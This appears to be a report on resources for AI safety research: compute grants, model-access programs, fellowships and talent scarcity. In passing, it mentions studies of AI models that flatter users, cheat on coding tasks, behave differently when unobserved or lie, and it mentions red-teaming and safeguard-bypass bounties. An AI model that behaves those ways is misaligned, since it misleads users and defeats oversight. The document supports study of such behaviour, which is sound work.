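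They also found a shift toward studying models built by companies. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers about BERT and related models at one leading conference more than tripled to 65, about 3 percent of the total. That count includes papers by company researchers as well as academics. More recently, Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied.

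Relying on company models saves academics a lot of money, but it lets companies influence which questions academics can study. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Without that code, outsiders can't easily trace a model's behavior to its training. Besiroglu and colleagues worry most about the loss of independent scrutiny, because academics have less reason than companies to hide a model's faults. They recommend that publicly funded computing for academics give priority to interpretability (the study of how models work internally), safety and security.

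### GPUs and citations

Chen and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the number of GPUs a paper used and its influence. One would expect a much stronger relationship if computing strongly limited the quality of research. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5 percent were among the most cited 10 percent for their conference and year, compared with 9.1 percent of the others.

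After adjusting for topic, conference, year and team size, ten times as much computing capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. Another way of comparing papers across fields gave a rise of only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The average number of citations rose much more, by 61 percent for the same tenfold increase, probably because a few papers that used a lot of hardware were cited very heavily. Such papers raise the average but hardly affect the typical ranking. This result matters more to a donor who thinks that most of the value of safety research comes from a handful of outstanding papers.

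These figures don't show what would happen if a team got more GPUs. Strong groups may attract both chips and citations, though adjusting for authors' earlier success reduced the link between the two only slightly. The hardware measure also ignores how long a team used its chips, so eight GPUs count the same whether they ran for an hour or a month. The data cover only finished papers, so they omit experiments that groups abandoned for lack of chips, which could make compute look less important than it is.

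Rejected papers might fill part of that gap, but only one of the conferences Hao and colleagues studied makes them public. Its rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than its accepted ones, though the two distributions were very similar.

### What safety research needs

These studies cover AI or language researchers in general, so applying them to safety requires judging which experiments safety researchers want to run. Training a model from scratch takes by far the most compute. Hao and colleagues found that papers on this initial training used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or using existing models, but that GPU use did not differ significantly by subject or method. Only 13 percent of the papers were about initial training.

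Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to reproduce Pythia, a family of small open language models from 2023, on hardware that academics might have. They found the fastest settings, then extrapolated the full training times from short test runs.

| Pythia model size (parameters) | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
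| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

An academic with four A100s can therefore test how training produces a behavior in a model with a billion parameters. At that size, the comparison described earlier, between models trained with and without stories about deceptive AI, would take 36 days. At 6.9 billion parameters it would take 340 days, which is longer than most academics could keep the chips and more than twice the length of the average project in Hao and colleagues' survey. Eight H100s would shorten that to 64 days and cost about $29,000 at the March 2026 rental price. A modest donation could make the larger experiment practical, although even a model of that size is tiny compared with those that worry safety researchers.

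Much safety research doesn't involve training a model from scratch. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning train it a little further, to give it a bad habit and then test methods for detecting the habit. They can also examine its internals for signs that it represents a statement as false while asserting it. Fifty-seven percent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents already used their GPUs to analyze models, and 70 to 80 percent used them for tasks such as fine-tuning and training small models.

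Even this work can be too big for a typical academic's hardware, because the model has to fit in the chips' memory. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least 25 such chips unless the researcher uses a compressed copy. The chips also need fast connections between machines, and 41 percent of respondents could not run a job across several machines. But a researcher may need the large model only briefly. Renting 32 H100s for 100 hours would cost about $11,000 at the median price advertised in October 2026. For academics with no cloud budget, a small grant for occasional rentals could be more useful than another permanent GPU.

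Companies could help at little cost by releasing small versions of their models alongside the large ones. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 76 percent of respondents said this would benefit their work. Researchers need no GPUs of their own for some other safety work, such as using an API to test how a company's model behaves in situations that appear unmonitored. Chen and colleagues point out that such work still uses a great deal of computing, which their data don't include because it runs on the company's machines.

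### The Berkeley compute grant

Some donors have paid for academic computing directly. In May 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing at Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) states that Steinhardt, his graduate students and other Berkeley affiliates will use it for research related to AI safety.

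The grant comes to about $863,000 a year, enough to rent 42 H100s around the clock at the March 2026 price. That is ten times the number of chips a typical academic has. The whole grant would buy about 80 H100s at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give, $130,000 for a machine with four, but would leave nothing for electricity or networking. The lab can run the larger Pythia comparison many times over, but the whole grant would rent the 48,000-chip cluster described earlier for only about 15 hours.

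The funder had supported both students and compute at Berkeley before. According to Open Philanthropy, an earlier grant gave Steinhardt $1.1 million over three years to fund students. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* records another $1.4 million over three years for a cluster that his lab would share with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A third grant, of $1.1 million, went toward a cluster for that center and included money for a part-time system administrator, according to Open Philanthropy. The administrator matters because, as Gil and Jha found, graduate students often have to maintain their lab's machines, which takes time from research.

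Money for chips makes more sense at a university than at many nonprofits, because university researchers cost much less. The $863,000 a year would pay 17 postdocs at $50,000 each, before benefits and overheads, but only two METR researchers in the middle of its salary range. A professor with a dozen able students and four GPUs is probably short of compute, while a nonprofit that has to pay $400,000 for its next researcher is more likely to be short of people it can afford.

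The lab's later papers would be weak evidence of whether the grant improved safety research, because Steinhardt's group was already successful enough to win several large grants and might have found chips elsewhere or chosen good projects that needed fewer. Donors could learn more by inviting many safety groups to apply for compute and choosing by lottery among those that reviewers rate about equally. Two years later, experts who don't know which groups won could judge the groups' research.

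## What access programs for frontier models provide

Researchers need a company's cooperation to study a closed model such as Claude or GPT in depth, even if they have plenty of chips. One way to get it is through an access program, which gives researchers free, cheap or deeper use of models or computing. Most programs provide more of what researchers could already buy. Companies give the access they don't sell mainly to a few partners they choose.

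### Levels of access

The most limited level of access is ordinary use of a released model through an API, which is enough to test whether a model flatters its users, cheats on a coding task or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Its main weakness is that tests can miss dangerous abilities. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester may not know whether it lacks the knowledge, refused to share it or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. Free credits pay for more of this use but don't provide a higher level of access.

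Some companies also show the probability that a model assigned to each possible next token. If a model answers "yes" to a question 1 percent of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 attempts, but a researcher who can see the probabilities can read the rate from a single attempt. Companies have a reason to hide the probabilities, because outsiders have used them to work out details of a model's size and structure.

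Fine-tuning access lets researchers uncover abilities that a company's model doesn't normally show. If a little training makes a model good at a dangerous task it had seemed unable to do, the model probably had most of the ability already. Companies differ in how freely they offer fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that OpenAI had a public fine-tuning service, while Anthropic offered it only as a preview through Amazon's cloud.

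Early access means testing a model before its release, while the company can still delay the release or fix problems the testers find. The company may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the filters around it. Testers can then see what the model could do for someone who had broken its safeguards. They usually have little time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models. But if a test runs longer, the company may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

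Internal records can include a model's training data, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. Even sharing very little of this can help evaluators. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. With the full test reports, an evaluator could also check whether the company had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

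Access to the parameters lets researchers read and change a model's internal activity as it runs. They can look for internal signs of lying, or alter the activity to bring out behavior that no prompt had revealed. The company can allow this without handing over the parameters by running the researchers' code on its own servers or inviting them to its offices, though either arrangement takes up staff time.

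The deepest level of access is that of an employee, which a company can also give to an outsider. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood. An outsider with this access may be able to combine all the other levels and ask the people who trained the model what they did.

Charnock and colleagues treat the depth of access, the information provided with it and the time allowed as separate choices. They suggest ordinary black-box access for minor updates, and access to the model's internals when it is far more capable than the last model or when the decision to release it depends on the test.

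### What companies offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers API credits, usually worth no more than $1,000. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications every three months and delivers the credits four to six weeks later. Someone who just misses a review could wait over four months, by which time OpenAI may well have released a new model. Anthropic reviews applications monthly. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, it receives thousands each month and doesn't reply to those it rejects.

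The credits work only on models that are already public, and the ordinary usage policy still applies. This makes things difficult for researchers whose work involves getting a model to break that policy. Anthropic suggests that they apply to its bug bounty, which pays people who find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic can also exempt researchers from the policy, but only if they already work closely with one of its employees.

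Token costs probably don't explain why these grants are small. If Anthropic approved 1,000 applications a month, the credits would be worth $12 million a year at customer prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure every three hours. Checking thousands of applicants for fraud and misuse may be a bigger obstacle.

In July 2026 OpenAI also began a much larger scheme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives academics free use of its frontier models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives a headline figure of 100,000 researchers. The scheme helps scientists use AI, but it is less useful for studying AI, because a controlled test may need thousands of identical runs through an API.

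Fellowships provide far more per person. Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now takes several cohorts a year, for four months each. Anthropic says each fellow gets $3,850 a week in pay and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months, that comes to a little more than $65,000 in pay and about $60,000 in compute, or about 90 cents of compute for every dollar of pay. At Redwood, the figure was 74 cents in 2024.

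Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program mainly use open-weight models and public APIs, which are also available to outsiders. The program gives them regular advice from Anthropic's researchers, which they couldn't easily get elsewhere. It has also grown beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including one on the performance of machine learning systems and one on economics and policy.

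OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April and said fellows would have no access to its internal systems. The pilot began in September and runs until February 2027. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* lists the same pay and compute budget as Anthropic's fellowship.

Thinking Machines Lab offers deeper access through Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's machines. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) invited applications for up to $50,000 in Tinker credits. One suggested project is to train a model in defensive hacking skills and measure how much better it also gets at attacking. Another is to look for safeguards that survive later attempts to train them away. An ordinary API account would not be enough for either project. The company's general research grants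 start at $5,000.

### Charitable and public programs

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lends researchers time on its GPU cluster. The cluster once had 256 A100s, according to the center's *Compute Cluster*, but *CAIS Compute Cluster*, a page from July 2025, lists only 80. That is still 20 times what a typical academic has. In April 2025 the center was not taking applications, and according to its form, it favored professors because capacity was limited. Jobs can run for 48 hours without special permission, and those that need many GPUs wait longer, according to the center's *New Project Approval Form*. These rules suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch. For instance, training the billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s would take nine 48-hour jobs in a row.

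Some charities simply pay researchers' costs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 grants averaging about $650 and totaling a little over $50,000, mostly for compute and API credits (BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*). MATS, the largest training program for safety researchers, gives participants $1,250 a week for living expenses and $2,000 a week for compute, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000 along with compute and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin.

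The Alignment Project is the largest of these programs devoted to alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 it had £27 million, about a fifth of which came from OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million). The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

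The grants can include cloud computing and API credits. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that contributed to the project, put Amazon's share of the computing at up to £5 million. But the project mainly pays people. Its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and much of that work needs no special access to a model.

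The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for summer 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public program, gives researchers computing, data and models from government and private partners. It covers all AI research, not only safety. NSF counts over 800 projects since the pilot began in January 2024.

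The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF announced an operations center, for which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). That money pays for coordination, training and support, so the amount of computing available still depends on the partners. MeriTalk reports that senators have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law.

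| Program | What it gives | Who can apply | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher credits | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | Public models only; credits expire after 12 months | Open in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic researcher credits | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | Safety and alignment researchers | Public models only; no exemption from usage policy | Open in mid-2026 |
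| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute, a mentor | People allowed to work in the US, UK or Canada; no doctorate needed | Full time for four months; public output | Next cohort in January 2027 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute, a mentor | Outside researchers and engineers | Paper, benchmark or dataset; no internal access | Pilot runs to February 2027 |
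| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | Adults, except most government employees | Company must approve some publications | Closed September 25, 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Time on 80 A100s | Mainly professors | Approved projects; 48-hour jobs | Closed to applications in April 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, with optional compute | Researchers in any discipline | Expert review | Closed; similar round unlikely in 2026 |
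| Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000, compute, a desk | Individuals and organizations | Strong preference for working on site | Closed October 31, 2026 |
| NAIRR | Computing, data and models | US researchers and educators | Depend on the resource | Moving from pilot to permanent program |

### What a grant of credits is worth

At $5 per million tokens, $1,000 in credits buys 200 million tokens, enough for 4 percent of the evaluation described earlier. A researcher in the middle of METR's pay range costs about $10,000 a week with benefits and taxes, so $1,000 pays for half a day of their time. The same amount would cover about a week's salary for a postdoc earning $50,000 a year.

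Applying also takes time. The METR researcher's time is worth about $250 an hour, so a two-hour application is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the $1,000 is better than even. For a postdoc, whose time costs about $25 an hour, a 5 percent chance is enough. These programs therefore make the most sense for students and early-career researchers, and OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with few resources.

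Larger grants, such as the $50,000 from Thinking Machines, change what a lab can do. That amount equals five weeks of the METR researcher's time or a year of the postdoc's salary. It could easily be worth more than another postdoc to an academic with able students, no cloud budget and a project that needs a lot of fine-tuning.

Credits are worth their face value only to a lab that would otherwise have bought the same service. Redwood spent $150,000 on OpenAI's models in 2024, so with $50,000 in OpenAI credits it could have spent that much more on salaries. The same amount in credits for Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, would have freed only what Redwood had planned to spend on that kind of fine-tuning, perhaps nothing. Both companies' credits expire after a year, so a lab can't save them indefinitely for a more interesting model.

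### What money does not buy

Nonprofits without credits can use donations to pay for model use, but they need the developer's permission to use unreleased models. Anthropic's credit program reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next models before release, though OpenAI decided who got access.

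A company can also restrict who may use a finished model. Because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026) had to rely on public evidence when it assessed the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them, which direct testing might have settled.

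Anthropic restricted access because it would also have helped criminals. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. That helped most researchers but not those who study dangerous abilities, because a hacking task sent to Fable 5 might have gone to the weaker model instead.

Companies also don't sell the details of how they trained a model, which could help rivals copy it or help someone get around its safeguards. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a model does well on their test because it generally behaves well or because its training included something very similar.

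Funding outside researchers doesn't oblige a company to act on what they find. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) points out that outside fellowships don't replace a company's internal decision-making. A fellow who discovers a serious fault can publish it but can't stop the company from releasing the model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

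Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets most of the deeper kinds of access. They can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and examine its internals. They also have no account that a company could suspend, and the model won't change or be withdrawn partway through an experiment, as a model served through an API can be.

Open-weight models are also close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December 2026 the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month gap matters little for most research. If a project takes six months from the first experiment to publication, even the best closed model will be six months old when the paper appears. The best open-weight model would be nine months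 behind.

The older model is usually adequate for studying how language models in general come to deceive or resist correction, but finding out whether a new ability has just appeared requires the newest models. Raschka's figure is based on overall benchmark scores, and the gap can be wider in a particular field. Epoch estimates six to seven months for cybersecurity. Both estimates cover only closed models that the public can use, so the gap with the models companies use internally is greater.

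Studying an open-weight model such as Kimi also can't show a researcher whether Claude has a hidden bad habit, because two models with similar scores may have been trained quite differently. This matters because millions of people rely on the particular model that a company sells. Published parameters don't reveal the training data either, unless the developer releases that too. The largest open-weight models are too big for the four GPUs a typical academic has, so using them in place of models that require a developer's permission costs money. For open-weight models, a donor's grant for chips, or credits for a service like Tinker, does buy deeper access.

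Researchers who use open-weight models depend less on companies. A developer can decide not to publish its next model, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded. If every company stopped publishing models, existing research could continue, though the models it studies would fall further behind the frontier.

### The dispute over dependence

Longpre, Kapoor and 21 others argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that access programs let companies choose their own examiners. They had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programs, and they complained that companies rejected applicants without explanation or never replied. They also knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account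 of one artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures.

Suspensions also affect researchers who keep their accounts. A researcher who needs the same account for other projects may avoid the topics most likely to get it suspended, and study a harmless trick instead of a dangerous one that needs attention.

The authors acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They spoke to people who had gone ahead with such research, so they may have missed those whom the rules deterred entirely. The paper is also nearly three years old, but two of the complaints still apply under Anthropic's current rules. The company doesn't explain rejections, and it grants exemptions from its usage policy only to researchers with a close collaborator on its staff.

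The critics have a more recent example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026). The terms let grantees own their results and encourage them to publish. But grantees must send the company any work that uses its materials or mentions the company, and may not publish that work until the company approves in writing. The terms don't limit the company's reasons for refusing. They also make grantees responsible for legal costs that their work causes the company, while capping what the company could owe them at $100.

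A grantee who found something embarrassing about the company's own open-weight model, Inkling, would need the company's permission to disclose it. A university may be able to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company may never refuse anyone. These terms would not bind a researcher who studied Inkling on rented chips, outside the program.

Defenders reply that much of this research would not happen without the programs. NSF says NAIRR made possible work that might otherwise have been "difficult or impossible to pursue". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders often struggle to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that companies have no special advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI presents its gift to the Alignment Project as support for those other kinds, and says the money doesn't influence which projects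 the institute selects.

These defenders run or fund the programs they praise. Their claim is plausible for large compute grants, since most academics have so little compute, but weak for $1,000 in credits, which many labs could pay for themselves.

Dependence on a company also matters more when access is deeper. A researcher who loses $1,000 in credits can buy more or switch to another company's model. A researcher who has spent three years building methods around a company's unreleased models could lose the whole research program, which gives them far more reason to stay on good terms with the company.

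### Evidence on results

The programs mostly publish counts of what they supported. Anthropic reports that over 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers and over 40 percent received full-time job offers. But cleverhack cites an estimate that the program accepts about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants, and people selected at that rate would probably have written papers anyway.

The job offers suggest that the fellows did good work, but they also make the program a recruiting channel for Anthropic. A nonprofit that hoped to hire the same people has to compete with Anthropic's pay. Anthropic says it has supported many other fellows who went on to safety work elsewhere, though it doesn't give a number.

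NSF's 800 projects and BlueDot's 77 grants likewise show activity but not how much of it the programs caused. The Alignment Project could measure its effect more easily because it has 60 winners to compare with 41 rejected finalists, all of whom had passed the first review. If experts compared the two groups' research in 2028, adjusting for the original reviewers' scores, they could estimate what the money added. They would also learn how many of the rejected projects went ahead with other funding.

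### Proposed remedies

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone. The first is a legal safe harbor: companies would not sue these researchers, who could otherwise face lawsuits under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. The second is a technical safe harbor: companies would try not to suspend the researchers' accounts and would offer a fair appeal when they did. OpenAI widened its existing legal protection to cover some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. It also lets suspended researchers appeal, but they must still follow its usage policy.

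The same paper suggests letting universities, charities or NAIRR decide who gets credits or deeper access, which neither promise would settle. Each institution would receive its own access keys and answer for any misuse by the researchers it chose. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers seeking data from Meta's social networks. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends an independently run program. Independent selection would make favoritism harder, but companies could still work with only a few friendly institutions, or give them nothing beyond ordinary API use.

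Companies contribute money to the Alignment Project, and a government institute and its expert reviewers choose which projects to fund. On a small scale, BlueDot gives researchers money to buy credits from whichever company they like. Neither arrangement requires a company to give researchers access to an unreleased model.

Companies that sign the EU's code commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code doesn't specify what access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues wrote their classification partly to fill that gap.

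Researchers are developing ways to test a model's internals that don't let the tester copy its parameters, but Charnock and colleagues judge these methods still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. Donors could pay for the engineering needed to make them practical, which would remove one of the companies' better reasons for refusing access.

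## Headcounts and interviews on which people are scarce

Chips and access to models help a nonprofit only if it has people who know how to use them. Pay records show what these people cost, but not which kinds are scarce. The evidence on scarcity is weaker and comes from rough headcounts, surveys of leaders and interviews with people who hire. Most of it suggests that the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can supervise them.

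### How many people work on AI safety

Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. For later years, 80,000 Hours relies on counts by Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2025 update raised those estimates to about 600 and 500, for a total of about 1,100, while Anthropic alone now employs nearly five times that many people.

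These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. For the update, McAleese listed 70 technical organizations and 45 others, then estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and published research. Many of the figures are educated guesses. The technical list included one organization twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there counted about 18.

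The list's largest omission may be university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. Of 954 safety papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a known link to a safety organization or funder. The list also missed many Chinese groups.

The growth between the two counts is uncertain too. The 2025 count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, although one of the center's staff said perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind. The estimate for the same center in the discussion of the 2022 count was five people. Some of the apparent fivefold growth outside technical research may therefore come from a looser definition.

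Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of people working in AI safety in 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed everything she could find on hiring in the field that spring and listed such a count as missing. The field probably has well over 1,100 people by now. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the field had stayed at its 2025 size of about 1,100, they would hold about nine in ten of the jobs, which is hard to believe.

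### Talent or money, 2015 to 2025

Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members focused mainly on where to donate. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that they were neglecting shortages of talent. It defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than donating the amount of the worker's salary.

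AI safety was one of 80,000 Hours' examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. Other rich donors were interested but saw too few researchers to fund. The skills took many years to learn and few people wanted to learn them, so "even raising salaries won't help significantly". 80,000 Hours was claiming that the supply of safety researchers was very inelastic.

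Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* records Vipul Naik raising a suspicion common among economists, that talent-constrained organizations might just be paying too little. This objection is harder to dismiss now that AI companies offer the same people a million dollars a year.

80,000 Hours surveyed 37 leaders of AI safety groups and of charities working on animal welfare and global health for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how constrained they were by talent at 2.8 and by funding at 1.5. They also stated how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, if that person could not work for anyone else either. The median was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one.

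If people were worth that much, organizations should have been hiring as fast as they could. In a follow-up post about these valuations, 80,000 Hours admits that the organizations hired only 30 to 50 people in a year and sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified. Part of the explanation is that leaders were valuing people they had already chosen and trained, whereas a new hire is worth less at first because somebody has to train them. Leaders also ignored what the person or the money could have achieved elsewhere. Their answers were unstable too, with the median for a senior hire tripling between 2017 and 2018 while the average fell. 80,000 Hours now advises against relying on these figures.

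Later in 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* partly retracted the original slogan, explaining that fields run short of specific skills but rarely of talent in general. A funder who hears only that a field lacks talent can't tell whether to pay for doctorates, management training or an office manager.

A later survey used better questions. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 leaders in effective altruism to compare their first-choice candidate with both their second choice and an empty post. For a senior job, they valued the first choice on average at $1.45 million more than an empty post but only $455,000 more than the second choice. An organization that loses its first choice to an AI company and hires its second would therefore keep about two thirds of the value. For junior jobs, the typical second choice was worth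 about $95,000, roughly what a junior employee costs, so leaving the post empty might be just as good.

Several respondents found these questions confusing, and most of them didn't run safety research groups. But their answers also show that organizations can need both talent and money. The organizations that valued people so highly estimated that they could also have used another $86 million within a year before the last dollar became half as useful as their current spending.

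Ten years after his 2015 article, Benjamin Todd argued for more donations to AI safety in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025). He said the field had grown quickly since ChatGPT and donations had not kept up. More than half of philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, and did not fully fund others, such as many think tanks outside the United States. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money.

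He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He estimated that the excluded groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded in that round. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million and gave over $19 million, but funding gaps remained. METR had enough money in the short term, but its computing budget was growing very fast.

Todd's argument is compatible with a shortage of people. A field can lack senior researchers while a think tank that the field's main donor won't support can't afford to keep its staff. His argument was also about a particular moment, since he expected new donors to cover the most pressing funding gaps within a couple of years.

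### The MATS interviews

The most detailed recent evidence on which people are scarce comes from MATS, a training program for safety researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organizations based on its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work. Teichman summarized his impressions without counting answers, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held a given view.

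The main finding was that many talented juniors want to enter the field, but organizations can't take them on because they have too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people well. An organization with money for ten more juniors may therefore be able to supervise only two.

The shortage changes whom organizations hire. If nobody has time to train a new employee, the organization needs someone who can work almost alone from the start, and most juniors can't. A bad hire also does more harm, because that person takes up supervision that a better one could have used. Managers therefore look for stronger evidence than a CV or an interview. According to MATS, they most trust a reference from a colleague they know who has worked with the candidate. One complaint in the report is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A good candidate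 from outside the field's social network will often have no reference from someone the manager knows.

This caution prolongs the shortage, because juniors are the only large source of future supervisors. Suppose, with invented figures, that each senior researcher supervises three juniors, and that half of them learn to supervise others after four years. Each senior then produces an average of 0.375 new seniors a year. If organizations become more selective and each senior supervises only one junior, the figure falls to 0.125. Each organization may be right to avoid beginners it can't train, but if they all do so, the field will have fewer supervisors in 2030.

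Fellowships let organizations watch a candidate work for months at someone else's expense, but several interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. MATS also suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed and independence, which would cost very little and might help candidates without well-connected friends.

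Some larger organizations could have supervised more people but couldn't get their own administrations to approve new posts, a problem that neither donations nor more training would fix.

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier MATS study based on 31 interviews from the first half of 2024, suggests that which researchers are scarce depends on an organization's size. It sorts researchers into "iterators," who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "connectors," who invent new lines, and "amplifiers," who manage people and projects. According to MATS, technical groups with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted iterators, while those with 10 to 30 mainly wanted amplifiers, presumably because a founder can't supervise twenty people as informally as four.

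In late 2025, organizations still wanted iterators most, but a majority of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Nobody has systematically checked how well the 2024 interviewees predicted what the field would need, so the newer forecast is a weak basis for a donor's five-year program.

### Fellowships and the jobs after them

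Training has grown much faster than supervision. Zurek found that many research fellowships accept under 3 percent of applicants, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Some programs accept fewer people than they have room for.

MATS is somewhat easier to enter. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program, according to MATS (2026). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* puts a typical cohort at about 120 fellows, which implies that roughly one applicant in 18 got in. A cohort also needs around 100 mentors, nearly one for each fellow. MATS can easily rent more desks, but it now runs three cohorts a year and has to find about 100 researchers with time to mentor each one.

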